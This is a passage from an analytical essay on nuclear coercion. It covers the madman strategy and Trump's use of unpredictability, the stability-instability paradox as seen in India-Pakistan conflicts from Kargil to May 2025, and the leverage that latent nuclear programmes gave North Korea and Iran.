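The political scientist Joshua Schwartz found somewhat more support for the strategy in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), which reports five survey experiments. He showed randomly chosen groups different versions of a story, varying whether a leader appeared mad, so that differences in their answers could be attributed to that change. He examined the reactions of people on the threatened side and of the leader's own public. Apparent madness gave the leader a limited advantage against a foreign adversary but a significant disadvantage at home.

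Seeming unstable can weaken a leader's threat if it turns voters, legislators or generals against him, because his opponent may expect them to restrain or replace him and decide to wait. Random assignment in the experiment avoids McManus's problem of reputations that grow out of existing conflicts. But the respondents were members of the public reading about imaginary crises, and a government with diplomats and intelligence reports may judge a foreign leader differently.

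### Trump's unpredictability

Donald Trump has openly recommended this approach. In an April 2016 speech, he said that the United States must "be more unpredictable". In October 2024, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he would not need military force to stop China from blockading Taiwan, because Xi Jinping respected him and knew he was crazy.

Trade talks with South Korea are the clearest case of a leader deliberately trying to seem mad. Axios reported in October 2017 that Trump had told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, not to give the Koreans a 30-day deadline for concessions, but to tell them that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" from the two countries' trade agreement. South Korea signed a revised agreement in September 2018. It doubled the number of cars that each American manufacturer could sell there under American safety standards, from 25,000 to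 50,000 a year, although no manufacturer had been filling the old quota. It also let the United States keep its tariff on Korean trucks for another twenty years. These concessions were real but small, and Trump was also threatening South Korea with steel tariffs at the time. They did not protect South Korea from new tariffs, which Trump imposed in 2025.

Trump's confrontation with North Korea was far more dangerous. On August 8, 2017, he said that further North Korean threats would meet "fire and fury like the world has never seen". The warning did not deter North Korea, which within four months fired two missiles over Japan, carried out its largest nuclear test and launched a missile that could probably reach the whole United States.

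North Korea then stopped its nuclear and long-range missile tests, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump in Singapore in June 2018. Fear of Trump may have contributed. But Kim had announced in November 2017 that his nuclear force was complete, so he had less need to test, and international sanctions had become much tighter. A second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons and resumed long-range missile tests in 2022.

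The episode also produced the kind of domestic opposition Schwartz studied. In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first congressional hearing in four decades on the president's authority to order a nuclear attack, and one senator said openly that colleagues feared Trump was too unstable to have that authority.

In his second term, Trump used similar methods against allies. He wanted Denmark to give up Greenland and had repeatedly declined to rule out force. On January 17, 2026, he announced a 10 per cent tariff on goods from Denmark and seven other European countries, to begin in February and rise to 25 per cent in June unless they agreed to a sale. When a reporter asked on January 20 how far he would go, he answered, "You'll find out." American share prices fell by about 2 per cent that day, and European governments discussed retaliation. On January 21 Trump ruled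 out force. He then withdrew the tariffs, although Denmark had not agreed to sell Greenland, and said that he and NATO's secretary general had agreed on the framework of a deal.

Six of the eight countries belonged to the European Union, which had accepted a 15 per cent American tariff the previous July to try to settle its trade dispute with Trump. When he threatened them again six months later, the European Parliament suspended work on approving that agreement.

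## Does the fear of nuclear war make smaller wars more likely?

A leader who acts mad wants his opponent to think that a crisis could end in nuclear war. The opposite belief may also be dangerous because, according to the stability-instability paradox, smaller conflicts become more tempting when all-out nuclear war looks unlikely.

### The paradox, step by step

The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the paradox in a 1965 essay, and Robert Jervis developed it in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). The argument starts from Schelling's credibility problem, which is that a threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons is hard to believe when both states have a second-strike capability. If the threat no longer deters, the state with the stronger army can attack and expect the war to stay conventional. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) quotes Snyder's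 conclusion that nuclear stability "tends to destabilize the conventional balance".

Western governments worried that the fear of nuclear war would make a smaller war in Europe more likely. In 1955, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions against about 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and at least 60 more in the western Soviet Union (Kapur 2005, *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*). The United States relied on nuclear threats to make up the difference, but these became harder to believe as the Soviet arsenal grew.

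Suppose an attacker is sure to win a conventional war, values the victory at 1 and puts the harm of a nuclear war at 100. By the earlier formula, it should attack only if the chance of nuclear war is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. It would therefore attack if the chance were 0.1 per cent, but not if it were 5 per cent.

Snyder added that one could argue the fear of nuclear war makes smaller wars less likely, because states also fear that a small war could gradually turn into a nuclear one. Jervis came to doubt that nuclear stability makes conventional war more likely, since an attacker could not be sure of controlling the situation.

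### Opposite requirements

Brinkmanship works only if the opponent thinks a confrontation may get out of hand, whereas the paradox requires an attacker to think it probably won't. The United States used brinkmanship in Europe to counter the paradox, trying to deter a Soviet invasion by raising the risk that it would end in nuclear war. Besides stationing troops as a trip wire, it placed nuclear weapons where an invading army would either overrun them or force their use. It also planned limited nuclear strikes, which would leave most Soviet cities intact as hostages, and strikes on Soviet nuclear forces.

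The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe. Kapur points out that this does not refute the paradox, because the American measures may have worked. It does not confirm the paradox either, since Soviet leaders may never have wanted to invade, and later studies questioned how large their conventional advantage was. Meanwhile, the two superpowers competed through proxy wars and repeated crises, which Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* treats as substitutes for direct fighting.

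### When the danger protects the challenger

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir since 1947, and the Line of Control divides the territory between them. Both could probably have assembled nuclear weapons by the late 1980s, and both tested them in 1998. Most scholars explained the continued violence by the stability-instability paradox, but Kapur noticed that they disagreed about how it worked. Some thought the fear of nuclear escalation made small wars possible, while others thought small wars were possible because that fear was absent.

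Kapur argues that the original paradox cannot explain South Asia because the state that wants to change the border is the weaker one. Pakistan could match India near the border at the start of a war, but India would have roughly 28 divisions to Pakistan's 21 after about six weeks and could win decisively over several months. If nuclear escalation looked very unlikely, India could answer any Pakistani incursion with a full-scale invasion, so Pakistan would have good reason not to provoke one.

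In his view, Pakistan has been able to attack because a full-scale war might turn nuclear. Suppose India values recovering a piece of lost territory at 1 and puts the harm of nuclear war at 100. It will launch a full-scale war only if the chance of nuclear use is below about 1 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent, India holds back, and Pakistan may keep what it has taken. But if the small attack also carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, Pakistan would be taking the same gamble that India refuses. The argument therefore holds only if the danger is low in a limited war and rises steeply if the war grows.

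| Who wants to change the border? | Full-scale war is very unlikely to turn nuclear | Full-scale war could well turn nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger state | It can attack and expect to win | Nuclear danger discourages an attack |
| The weaker state | Fear of conventional defeat discourages an attack | It can make a limited attack behind a nuclear shield |

This is a form of brinkmanship, because Pakistan starts a limited conflict and leaves India to decide whether to take the step that could lead to disaster. The danger may also alarm other governments, which might then press India to negotiate over Kashmir. Jalil Jilani, a Pakistani foreign ministry official, told Kapur that conventional fighting could always "get out of hand", and that this risk both deterred India and gave the rest of the world a stake in peace.

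Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when Pakistan began supporting the insurgency in Indian Kashmir, told Kapur in 2004 that the ability to ward off an Indian attack "may have led to the conclusion" that a small uprising could draw international attention. Bailo and Goldsmith object to Kapur's use of a similar Bhutto interview in a later article, because believing that one has a deterrent does not prove that one has become bolder. In the 2004 interview, Bhutto does connect the two, but only tentatively and fifteen years after the events. The insurgency also had local causes, including decades of Indian misrule and rigged elections.

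### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999, soldiers of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and occupied mountain positions overlooking an important Indian supply road. Pakistan claimed they were irregular fighters. They held a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a front of about 150 kilometres by the time India discovered the extent of the incursion in May. India increased its force in the sector from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 and began air strikes on May 26.

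India's government ordered its army and air force not to cross the Line of Control, although this meant attacking uphill against dug-in soldiers, mostly above 15,000 feet. When Pakistan attacked in Kashmir in 1965, India had responded by invading Pakistan elsewhere. This time it assembled a fleet that could have blockaded Karachi, but did not use it. The Pakistani government also kept the fighting to one sector.

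The nuclear signals were few and ambiguous. At the end of May, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said Pakistan would not hesitate to use "any weapon" in its arsenal to defend its territory. Bruce Riedel, a White House official, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear missiles, and that President Clinton confronted Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif about them on July 4. Pervez Musharraf, then head of the army, denied this in his memoirs and claimed that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999. If Riedel is right, Sharif, who seemed surprised by the news, may not have known about the danger his own army was creating.

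At the July 4 meeting, Sharif agreed to withdraw. India had already recaptured several heights, and the fighting ended later that month after more than 1,000 soldiers had died. Clinton promised to take a "personal interest" in Indian-Pakistani efforts to settle the Kashmir dispute, but Pakistan gained no territory.

Kargil fits Kapur's explanation better than Snyder's, because a much weaker state attacked and the stronger one did not respond with full-scale war. *Restraining Kargil* (Gerchicoff 2013) also credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the war small. Yet it is hard to prove that nuclear weapons caused India's restraint. In a 2005 article, Kapur attributes it at least partly to fear of a nuclear response, citing an interview with India's army chief, V. P. Malik. But according to Bailo and Goldsmith, Malik says in Kapur's 2008 article that India stayed behind the Line of Control (LoC)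 mainly to win international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly replies that world opinion would not have restrained a government facing an angry public and an approaching election. India was also regaining the heights without crossing the LoC, so it had less reason to widen the war.

Pakistan's motives are also disputed. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects the usual account of Kargil, although the attack came only a year after the nuclear tests. Pakistani officers had wanted to respond in kind since India seized the nearby Siachen Glacier in 1984. Bhutto said as prime minister she had turned down an army plan for an offensive in Kashmir, so the idea of such an attack predated the tests.

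Outside governments became involved, as Pakistani leaders had hoped, but they pressed Pakistan to withdraw. A mediator who fears nuclear war wants the fighting to stop, and the quickest way to stop it may be to make the side that started it withdraw. A state that creates a danger can therefore attract a mediator without gaining any leverage over that mediator.

### India moves the limits

Indian leaders concluded from Kargil that they could fight limited wars too. Malik told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way" and that if Pakistan could attack without starting a nuclear war, so could India. George Fernandes, India's defence minister at the time, thought Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons because it might be "completely wiped out" in an exchange, while India would lose part of its population.

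After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India sent about 500,000 troops to the border and threatened a limited war. It withdrew them from October 2002 without attacking, partly because of the nuclear risk and partly because it had lost the element of surprise and Pakistan was an American ally in Afghanistan. *How Nuclear South Asia Is Like Cold War Europe* (Cohen 2013) suggests that fear of nuclear war during this standoff may have made Musharraf more moderate, as Cohen thinks a similar fear had moderated Khrushchev forty years earlier. Cohen defends the original paradox against Kapur and argues that challengers become less aggressive after such a scare.

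India later went further in response to attacks it blamed on groups based in Pakistan. In September 2016 it said its soldiers had raided camps across the LoC. In February 2019 its aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. Pakistan launched air strikes the next day, shot down an Indian jet and soon returned the captured pilot. Each time both sides avoided a larger war, India had more reason to think it could safely cross the next limit.

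### May 2025

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers that Pakistan depends on for irrigation. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war.

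On May 7 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani Kashmir, including Bahawalpur and Muridke in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. It described the targets as terrorist infrastructure and stressed that it had not attacked military bases. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft in response, and India later acknowledged losing some, without giving a number. Over the next two days the two countries attacked each other with drones, exchanged heavy artillery fire along the LoC and began to strike air defences and other military targets. Early on May 10, India struck several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases the same day.

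The limit that had held at Kargil no longer applied, and India no longer restricted itself to non-military targets. But neither army tried to seize territory, neither navy attacked, and India said its aircraft had fired from inside Indian airspace.

Pakistan again sent mixed nuclear signals. In late April its railways minister, Hanif Abbasi, said the country's missiles and 130 warheads were not for show. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said Pakistan would use nuclear weapons only if its existence was threatened. Pakistan tested a ballistic missile on May 3. On the morning of May 10, its military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal. Asif then said no meeting was planned. The announcement could still have alarmed foreign governments, and the denial let Pakistan avoid an open threat.

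President Trump announced a ceasefire that afternoon and credited American mediation. Vice President JD Vance had said two days earlier that the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business", but he and Secretary of State Marco Rubio then held intensive calls with both governments. Pakistan thanked Trump, but India insisted that the two militaries had arranged the ceasefire between themselves after a Pakistani officer telephoned his Indian counterpart. Both accounts may be partly true, since American pressure could have led to that call.

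Neither explanation covers the whole conflict. If Pakistan's army or intelligence service was behind the Pahalgam attack, the attack fits Kapur's account of a weaker state using proxies under nuclear protection. If not, it isn't evidence about Pakistan's willingness to take risks. India's strikes are closer to Snyder's logic, because India, the stronger state, used force believing that nuclear war was unlikely. But India was trying to punish Pakistan and deter further attacks, not to take territory.

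Kapur had predicted that India would respond more forcefully if it became confident about nuclear stability. In 2005 he thought the region could still become calmer, because Pakistan had begun to restrain cross-border violence. The fighting in 2025 shows that the same confidence can also lead to deeper strikes, and that a country under attack may retaliate instead of becoming more cautious.

In the model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, the nuclear era is more peaceful overall, but the conflicts that do occur may be more aggressive and decisive. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was intense and lasted four days, whereas the battle for Kargil in 1999 took more than two months. But the 2025 fighting was not decisive, since both governments claimed victory.

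### A bluff, or a limit nobody reached?

On May 12 Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and had only paused its operation. Drèze (2025), in *Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path*, warns against the belief that India had exposed a Pakistani bluff and could now strike at will. He notes that India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, had also called Pakistan too irresponsible to be trusted with nuclear weapons, which, if true, would make it unsafe to call Pakistan's bluff.

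India's strikes show that Pakistan was not willing to use nuclear weapons over four days of air attacks, but not what it would do if Indian tanks were approaching Lahore. Pakistan's nuclear deterrent may have failed to prevent air strikes and still have kept India from invading.

The dispute remained unsettled in the months after the ceasefire, and India kept the water treaty suspended. In August 2025 Indian media reported that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, had told a private dinner in Florida that if Pakistan were going down, it would take "half the world" with it. Pakistan said the press had distorted his remarks. In September Pakistan signed a mutual defence agreement with Saudi Arabia.

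On November 10, 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. Indian officials had said in May that they would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. The government called the explosion terrorism but did not formally blame the Pakistani state and did not launch strikes in the weeks that followed. India had not committed itself to respond automatically to every attack.

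### Is the pattern general?

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested the paradox on pairs of states throughout the international system. Each observation covered one pair in one year (a "dyad-year") and recorded whether the two states had a military dispute and how serious it became. When only one state had nuclear weapons, disputes and war were both more likely. When both had them, war was much less likely, but the states took more risks in lower-level disputes, as the paradox predicts.

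Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, re-examined the question with methods they considered more suitable. They report that the earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In their own results, these pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor were they significantly more or less aggressive at low levels.

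The original estimate cannot be taken literally. Bailo and Goldsmith count only 1,115 dyad-years between 1954 and 2010 in which both states had nuclear weapons. Even if all other pairs had fought a war every year, a rate 2.7 million times lower would mean one war in 2.7 million dyad-years, which a sample this small could not establish. A regression can produce such figures when a group has almost no wars, because the best estimate of its risk is close to zero. Kargil alone, which passes the usual threshold for a war of 1,000 battle deaths, gives a rate of one war in 1,115 dyad-years.

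Bell and Miller's results do not rule out an effect of nuclear weapons, since a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. They also found that pairs of states with one nuclear power had more low-level conflict, though not more war. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* disputes this finding, arguing that Bell and Miller should not have pooled such different pairs. It finds weaker evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners but robust evidence that the weapons deter.

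Most pairs of states have nothing to fight about, so averages across pairs are misleading. On Bailo and Goldsmith's conflict scale, where 0 means no dispute, nuclear pairs average 0.25 and pairs without nuclear weapons average 0.01. This gap is not good evidence for the paradox, because the non-nuclear pairs include many distant countries with little contact, and one unusually hostile pair raises the nuclear average. India and Pakistan average 3.54, and they account for roughly a quarter of the conflict among nuclear pairs despite making up only about 2 per cent of the dyad-years.

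Bailo and Goldsmith therefore asked how much conflict particular rivals would have had without nuclear weapons. For each nuclear pair, they built an artificial comparison by combining other pairs so that the blend resembled the nuclear pair's earlier record. Their substitute for India and Pakistan is 57 per cent Egypt–Israel and 32 per cent Greece–Turkey, with the rest made up of Nicaragua–Costa Rica and Chile–Argentina. It matches the real pair fairly well until 1990, when they start counting Pakistan as a nuclear state. After that, conflict between India and Pakistan rises sharply, while the level in the substitute hardly changes.

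They found no such rise for China and India after 1988 or for North Korea and the United States after 2006, although they had only four years of data for North Korea. The rise between India and Pakistan may have another cause, since the Kashmir insurgency began at almost the same time. The scale also gives every war with at least 1,000 deaths on a side the same fatality score, so it doesn't show how much larger the wars of 1965 and 1971 were than Kargil.

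These studies mostly count fighting between the two states, so they miss much of what Pakistan did in Kashmir during the 1990s. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's discussion of the article, *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, counts proxy wars, covert action, military aid and cyber operations as indirect conflict. Nuclear states also tend to have wide interests and many clients to arm, so nuclear weapons may not explain all of the difference. Still, the evidence that nuclear rivals take more risks short of open war is broader for indirect conflict than for direct fighting, where it comes mainly from India and Pakistan.

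## Can a state bargain with a bomb it has not built?

Some governments have tried to benefit from nuclear weapons they could build but had not built, unlike India and Pakistan, which threatened each other with weapons they already had. In March 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether this happened "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, whose earlier work with Sechser dealt with threats by nuclear-armed states, opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) with this warning.

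A state has nuclear latency when it has the technical ability to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Latency is a matter of degree. The hardest step is producing fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs, and countries have taken about ten years on average to produce it in quantity. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann counted 33 countries that have had facilities for this work since the 1940s, though some of the facilities were only laboratories. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons.

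Breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb after deciding to arm. Turning the material into a weapon takes more time. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that Iran could produce the material in less than two weeks and a weapon in several more months. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan would need up to a year to build a crude weapon. Some other analysts have suggested less than six months, and others two years.

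### Deterring, demanding and hedging

A state can try to deter an attack by threatening to build a bomb if attacked, as Yugoslavia did. It can also rely on the attacker's fear that a long war would give it time to finish a bomb and use it, or leave others unsure whether it already has one. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Saddam Hussein might have a bomb. Saddam had begun a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991. The coalition attacked anyway and drove his army out of Kuwait by the end of February.

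The main weakness of such a deterrent is delay, as Iraq's defeat illustrates. An attacker may expect to win, or to destroy the nuclear plants, before the bomb is ready. Building a bomb is also expensive and invites sanctions, so a threat to build one over a minor dispute is hard to believe.

Compellence with latency means offering to stop short of building a bomb in return for something. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, cites a 1975 American intelligence assessment that found several allies had tried this on Washington. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted military aid and defence commitments, and Japan wanted Okinawa back. The CIA expected such cases to become more common.

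Hedging means deliberately keeping open the option to build a bomb in case the world becomes more dangerous. A state can hedge without threatening or demanding anything. Japan has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts international inspections, but two of its former defence ministers have described its civilian nuclear industry as a deterrent.

### Too little, enough, too much

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state has the most leverage partway to a bomb, around the point where it first becomes able to produce fissile material. Before then, its threat to arm is too remote to worry other states. Further progress reduces its leverage, because other states readily believe the threat but find it hard to believe a promise to stop.

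The formula for the madman strategy, (p − q)D > k, also fits this problem. Here p and q are the chances that the state arms after a refusal and after a concession, D is the harm its bomb would do the target, and k is again the cost of conceding. With invented values of D = 100 and k = 25:

| Capability | Chance of arming after a refusal (p) | Chance of arming after a concession (q) | (p − q)D | Should the target concede? |
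|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 2% | 8 | No |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 40 | Yes |
| High | 90% | 70% | 20 | No |

Volpe gives two reasons why q rises with capability. A state with more to give up must do more to prove it has done so, and a mature nuclear programme is harder to reverse. He tested the argument on South Korea, Japan and North Korea. In the 1970s South Korea was near the bottom of the capability range and still trying to buy a plutonium plant from France. The American ambassador wanted Seoul told that "far more than our nuclear support is at stake", and South Korea gave up the purchase.

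*Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe's dissertation, discusses lowering q through limits on breakout capacity, third-party mediation and confidence-building measures. If inspections cut the last figure for q in the table from 70 to 40 per cent, (p − q)D rises to 50 and the target should concede after all. Volpe expects this reassurance to become too burdensome as a programme advances. Fuhrmann is more optimistic. He thinks even a state close to a bomb can reassure others by obeying the Non-Proliferation Treaty and avoiding work useful only for weapons, and that being closer generally brings more influence.

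### What the statistics show

In 2015 Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach introduced a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants. They found that states with nuclear latency were less likely to become targets in military disputes, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). In 2017 Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded nearly the opposite, that latency "by itself provides few security benefits" and makes a state more likely to face coercion or pressure meant to stop it from arming.

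Both studies are hard to interpret causally. Some states build such plants because they already feel threatened, which would make latency look more dangerous than it is. Others build them under American protection, which would make latency look safer than it is. Fuhrmann, reviewing both studies, one of them his own, doubts that they establish cause and effect. He also thinks both addressed too simple a question, since they did not examine when latency deters.

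His 2024 book therefore separates "restrained" programmes, in which a state keeps the option of a bomb open, from "unrestrained" ones, in which it races to build one. In one test, he used votes at the United Nations to measure how similar the positions of rival states were from 1946 to 2010. He compared changes over time in similar pairs to estimate what happened after one rival gained the ability to produce fissile material. The two states' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar over at least the next six years if the programme was restrained, and 10 to 32 per cent less similar if it was unrestrained.

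UN votes are a weak measure of leverage, because a government can change its vote without giving up anything important. Fuhrmann's more relevant findings are that states with restrained programmes experienced fewer international crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. American allies with such programmes eventually received more American troops. Unrestrained programmes deterred much less reliably and carried a serious risk of arms races and preventive attacks. In earlier work with Sarah Kreps, Fuhrmann found eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants to stop it from arming.

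It is difficult to decide which programmes were restrained. Fuhrmann classified them by what their owners were doing, but deterrence depends on what the rival believes, and officials within one government may disagree about whether a programme is restrained. This is partly why he regards his statistics as secondary to his case studies.

### North Korea sells a freeze

North Korea came closest to Volpe's ideal in the early 1990s. It had a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium at Yongbyon, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, but in May 1994 it began unloading reactor fuel that held enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and its artillery could reach Seoul.

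Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and obtained an offer to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea stopped producing plutonium, subject to inspection, and promised to dismantle the plants eventually. In return, the United States agreed to arrange the supply of two nuclear power reactors, along with 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

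Inspectors could see that Yongbyon was idle, but not what North Korea was doing elsewhere. In October 2002 American officials confronted the North Koreans with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, then left the treaty in January 2003. By then the promised reactors were years behind schedule, so each side could accuse the other of breaking its word.

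A year later North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a glass jar of plutonium and told his delegation it had now seen their deterrent. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The freeze had stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, a considerable result for the United States. But it had also given North Korea fuel and time, and had left the country able to arm.

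### Iran's bargain and its collapse

Iran began bargaining from a weaker position. An opposition group revealed two of its secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq the following March. Volpe quotes a former spokesman for Iran's negotiators, who said Tehran adopted a strategy of "turning threats into opportunities" by seeking the largest possible concessions in return for cooperation. Iran suspended enrichment under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany in October 2003, but the Europeans wanted a permanent halt. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions.

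By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 let it keep about 5,000 running. In 2005, when Iran had far fewer machines, European negotiators had refused to accept any enrichment. Greater capability brought Iran better terms, which seems to count against Volpe. But the deal also required intrusive inspections and the removal of most of Iran's enriched uranium, which fits his claim that a more capable state must concede more to reassure others. The American government estimated that the limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

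President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, so Iran lost much of the reward for the limits it had accepted. Volpe concentrates on whether others can trust the state that offers to stop, but that state must also be able to trust what it is promised in return.

Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step, saying it would reverse the steps in return for sanctions relief. The remaining signatories did little to make up for Iran's losses, as *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* points out, and President Biden failed to revive the agreement. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level normally used in weapons. By June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of it, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

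After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Iran used its nuclear programme as cover for attacks by its allies in the region. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, fear that Iran might advance towards a bomb seems to have helped restrain the American response at first. Iranian officials also began to threaten openly to build nuclear weapons if others crossed certain lines. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would have no choice but to change its military doctrine if its existence were threatened.

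These threats became more dangerous to make as Iran's other defences failed. Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, in the autumn of 2024, and destroyed much of Iran's own air defence that October. According to the same article, Iranian leaders came to see the nuclear programme as both a more important protection and a target. They tried to reduce tensions while quietly advancing work relevant to building a weapon.

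### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The United States and Iran opened new talks in April 2025. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next round was due, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On June 22 American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site at Isfahan. The next day Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed on June 24. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) interprets Iran's limited retaliation as a way to keep stronger options in reserve.

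Fuhrmann argued that advanced programmes are harder to attack because their plants are scattered and sometimes buried. Fordow lies about 300 feet below a mountain, but bombers still hit it. The effect of the strikes is less certain. American military intelligence initially suggested that they had delayed Iran's programme by months, whereas the CIA's director said that key facilities would take years to rebuild. Inspectors also lost track of the enriched uranium.

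UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and three further rounds of talks in early 2026, the last on February 26, ended without an agreement. Two days later the United States and Israel began a much larger war, in which they killed Khamenei (Rathbun, 2026, *Failure of US–Iran Talks Was All Too Predictable*). Iran struck Israel and Gulf states that host American bases, and partly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

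A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum on June 17, which gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a permanent settlement. *Fighting While Talking* (Curlee and Tabatabai, 2026) criticises its terms as far more generous to Iran than earlier American governments would have accepted. The United States agreed to end all sanctions and to withdraw its forces from Iran's vicinity after a final deal. The memorandum repeated Iran's claim that it would not acquire a nuclear weapon but contained no measures to verify this. The two sides exchanged fire again in July, and Washington paused its strikes in early August. By mid-August the nuclear question was still unresolved, and satellite images showed Iran rebuilding damaged nuclear and missile sites.

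Iran's bargaining power in the summer of 2026 came largely from its ability to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. About 110 ships a day had passed through the strait before the war. Traffic recovered to 49 on July 7, then fell to 13 after new attacks. Iran could start or stop the disruption immediately, so its threat to continue and its promise to stop were easier to test than anything it could offer on a future bomb. Its nuclear programme remained a bargaining chip, but *Beyond Maximalism* (Toossi, 2026) treats it as one danger among several in an unstable region, alongside blockades and military brinkmanship.

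### When latency is brinkmanship

A new nuclear power would mainly endanger its rivals, so a threat to build a bomb does not by itself involve a shared catastrophic risk. The risk becomes shared when progress towards a bomb raises the chance of a war that would also devastate the state building it. Such progress then meets the first of the four conditions for leverage.

North Korea met all four conditions in 1994. It unloaded its reactor fuel openly, the risk of war rose for everyone on the peninsula, and it offered a freeze in return for a deal. Iran's public breaches after 2019 also qualify, because Tehran tied them to sanctions relief and said it could reverse them. Japan's hedging does not qualify, because it raises no comparable danger to obtain a concession. Secret weapons work does not qualify either, because an opponent cannot respond to it before discovering it. Iran's threats in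 2024 fell short because a concession has to lower the danger, and Israel's government did not believe Iran would stay unarmed if left alone.

This disbelief explains much of the risk of preventive attack, the main hazard of latency. Suppose a rival puts the harm of a hostile bomb at 100 and its losses from attacking at 20. If it expects a 10 per cent chance that the state will arm when left alone and a 30 per cent chance after an attack, attacking makes matters worse, and the threat to arm deters it. If it expects a 60 per cent chance when the state is left alone and 30 per cent after an attack, attacking reduces the expected harm by 30 for a loss of 20. The chance of arming after an attack is the same in both cases, so the decision turns on how likely the rival thinks the state is to arm if left alone.

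A state that could build a bomb but has not done so cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons if it is attacked. Its opponent can therefore try to destroy the nuclear program instead of conceding or living with the danger. North Korea's artillery made such an attack very dangerous in 1994. Iran had relied on Hezbollah and its own missiles to deter one, and Israel attacked after weakening both. An AI project that is close to a threshold but has not crossed it might share this weakness.

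*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* treats Iran as an important test of Fuhrmann's theory, because Iran could produce fissile material, had a great deal at stake and had not clearly committed to a bomb, yet its deterrent failed. Fuhrmann can reply that Israel saw the programme as unrestrained, and that he never claimed latency always works. But if we judge restraint by whether the rival attacked, the theory can explain any outcome. A fairer test would use what Israeli and American officials believed before June 2025. American intelligence agencies did not share Israel's view, having judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon.

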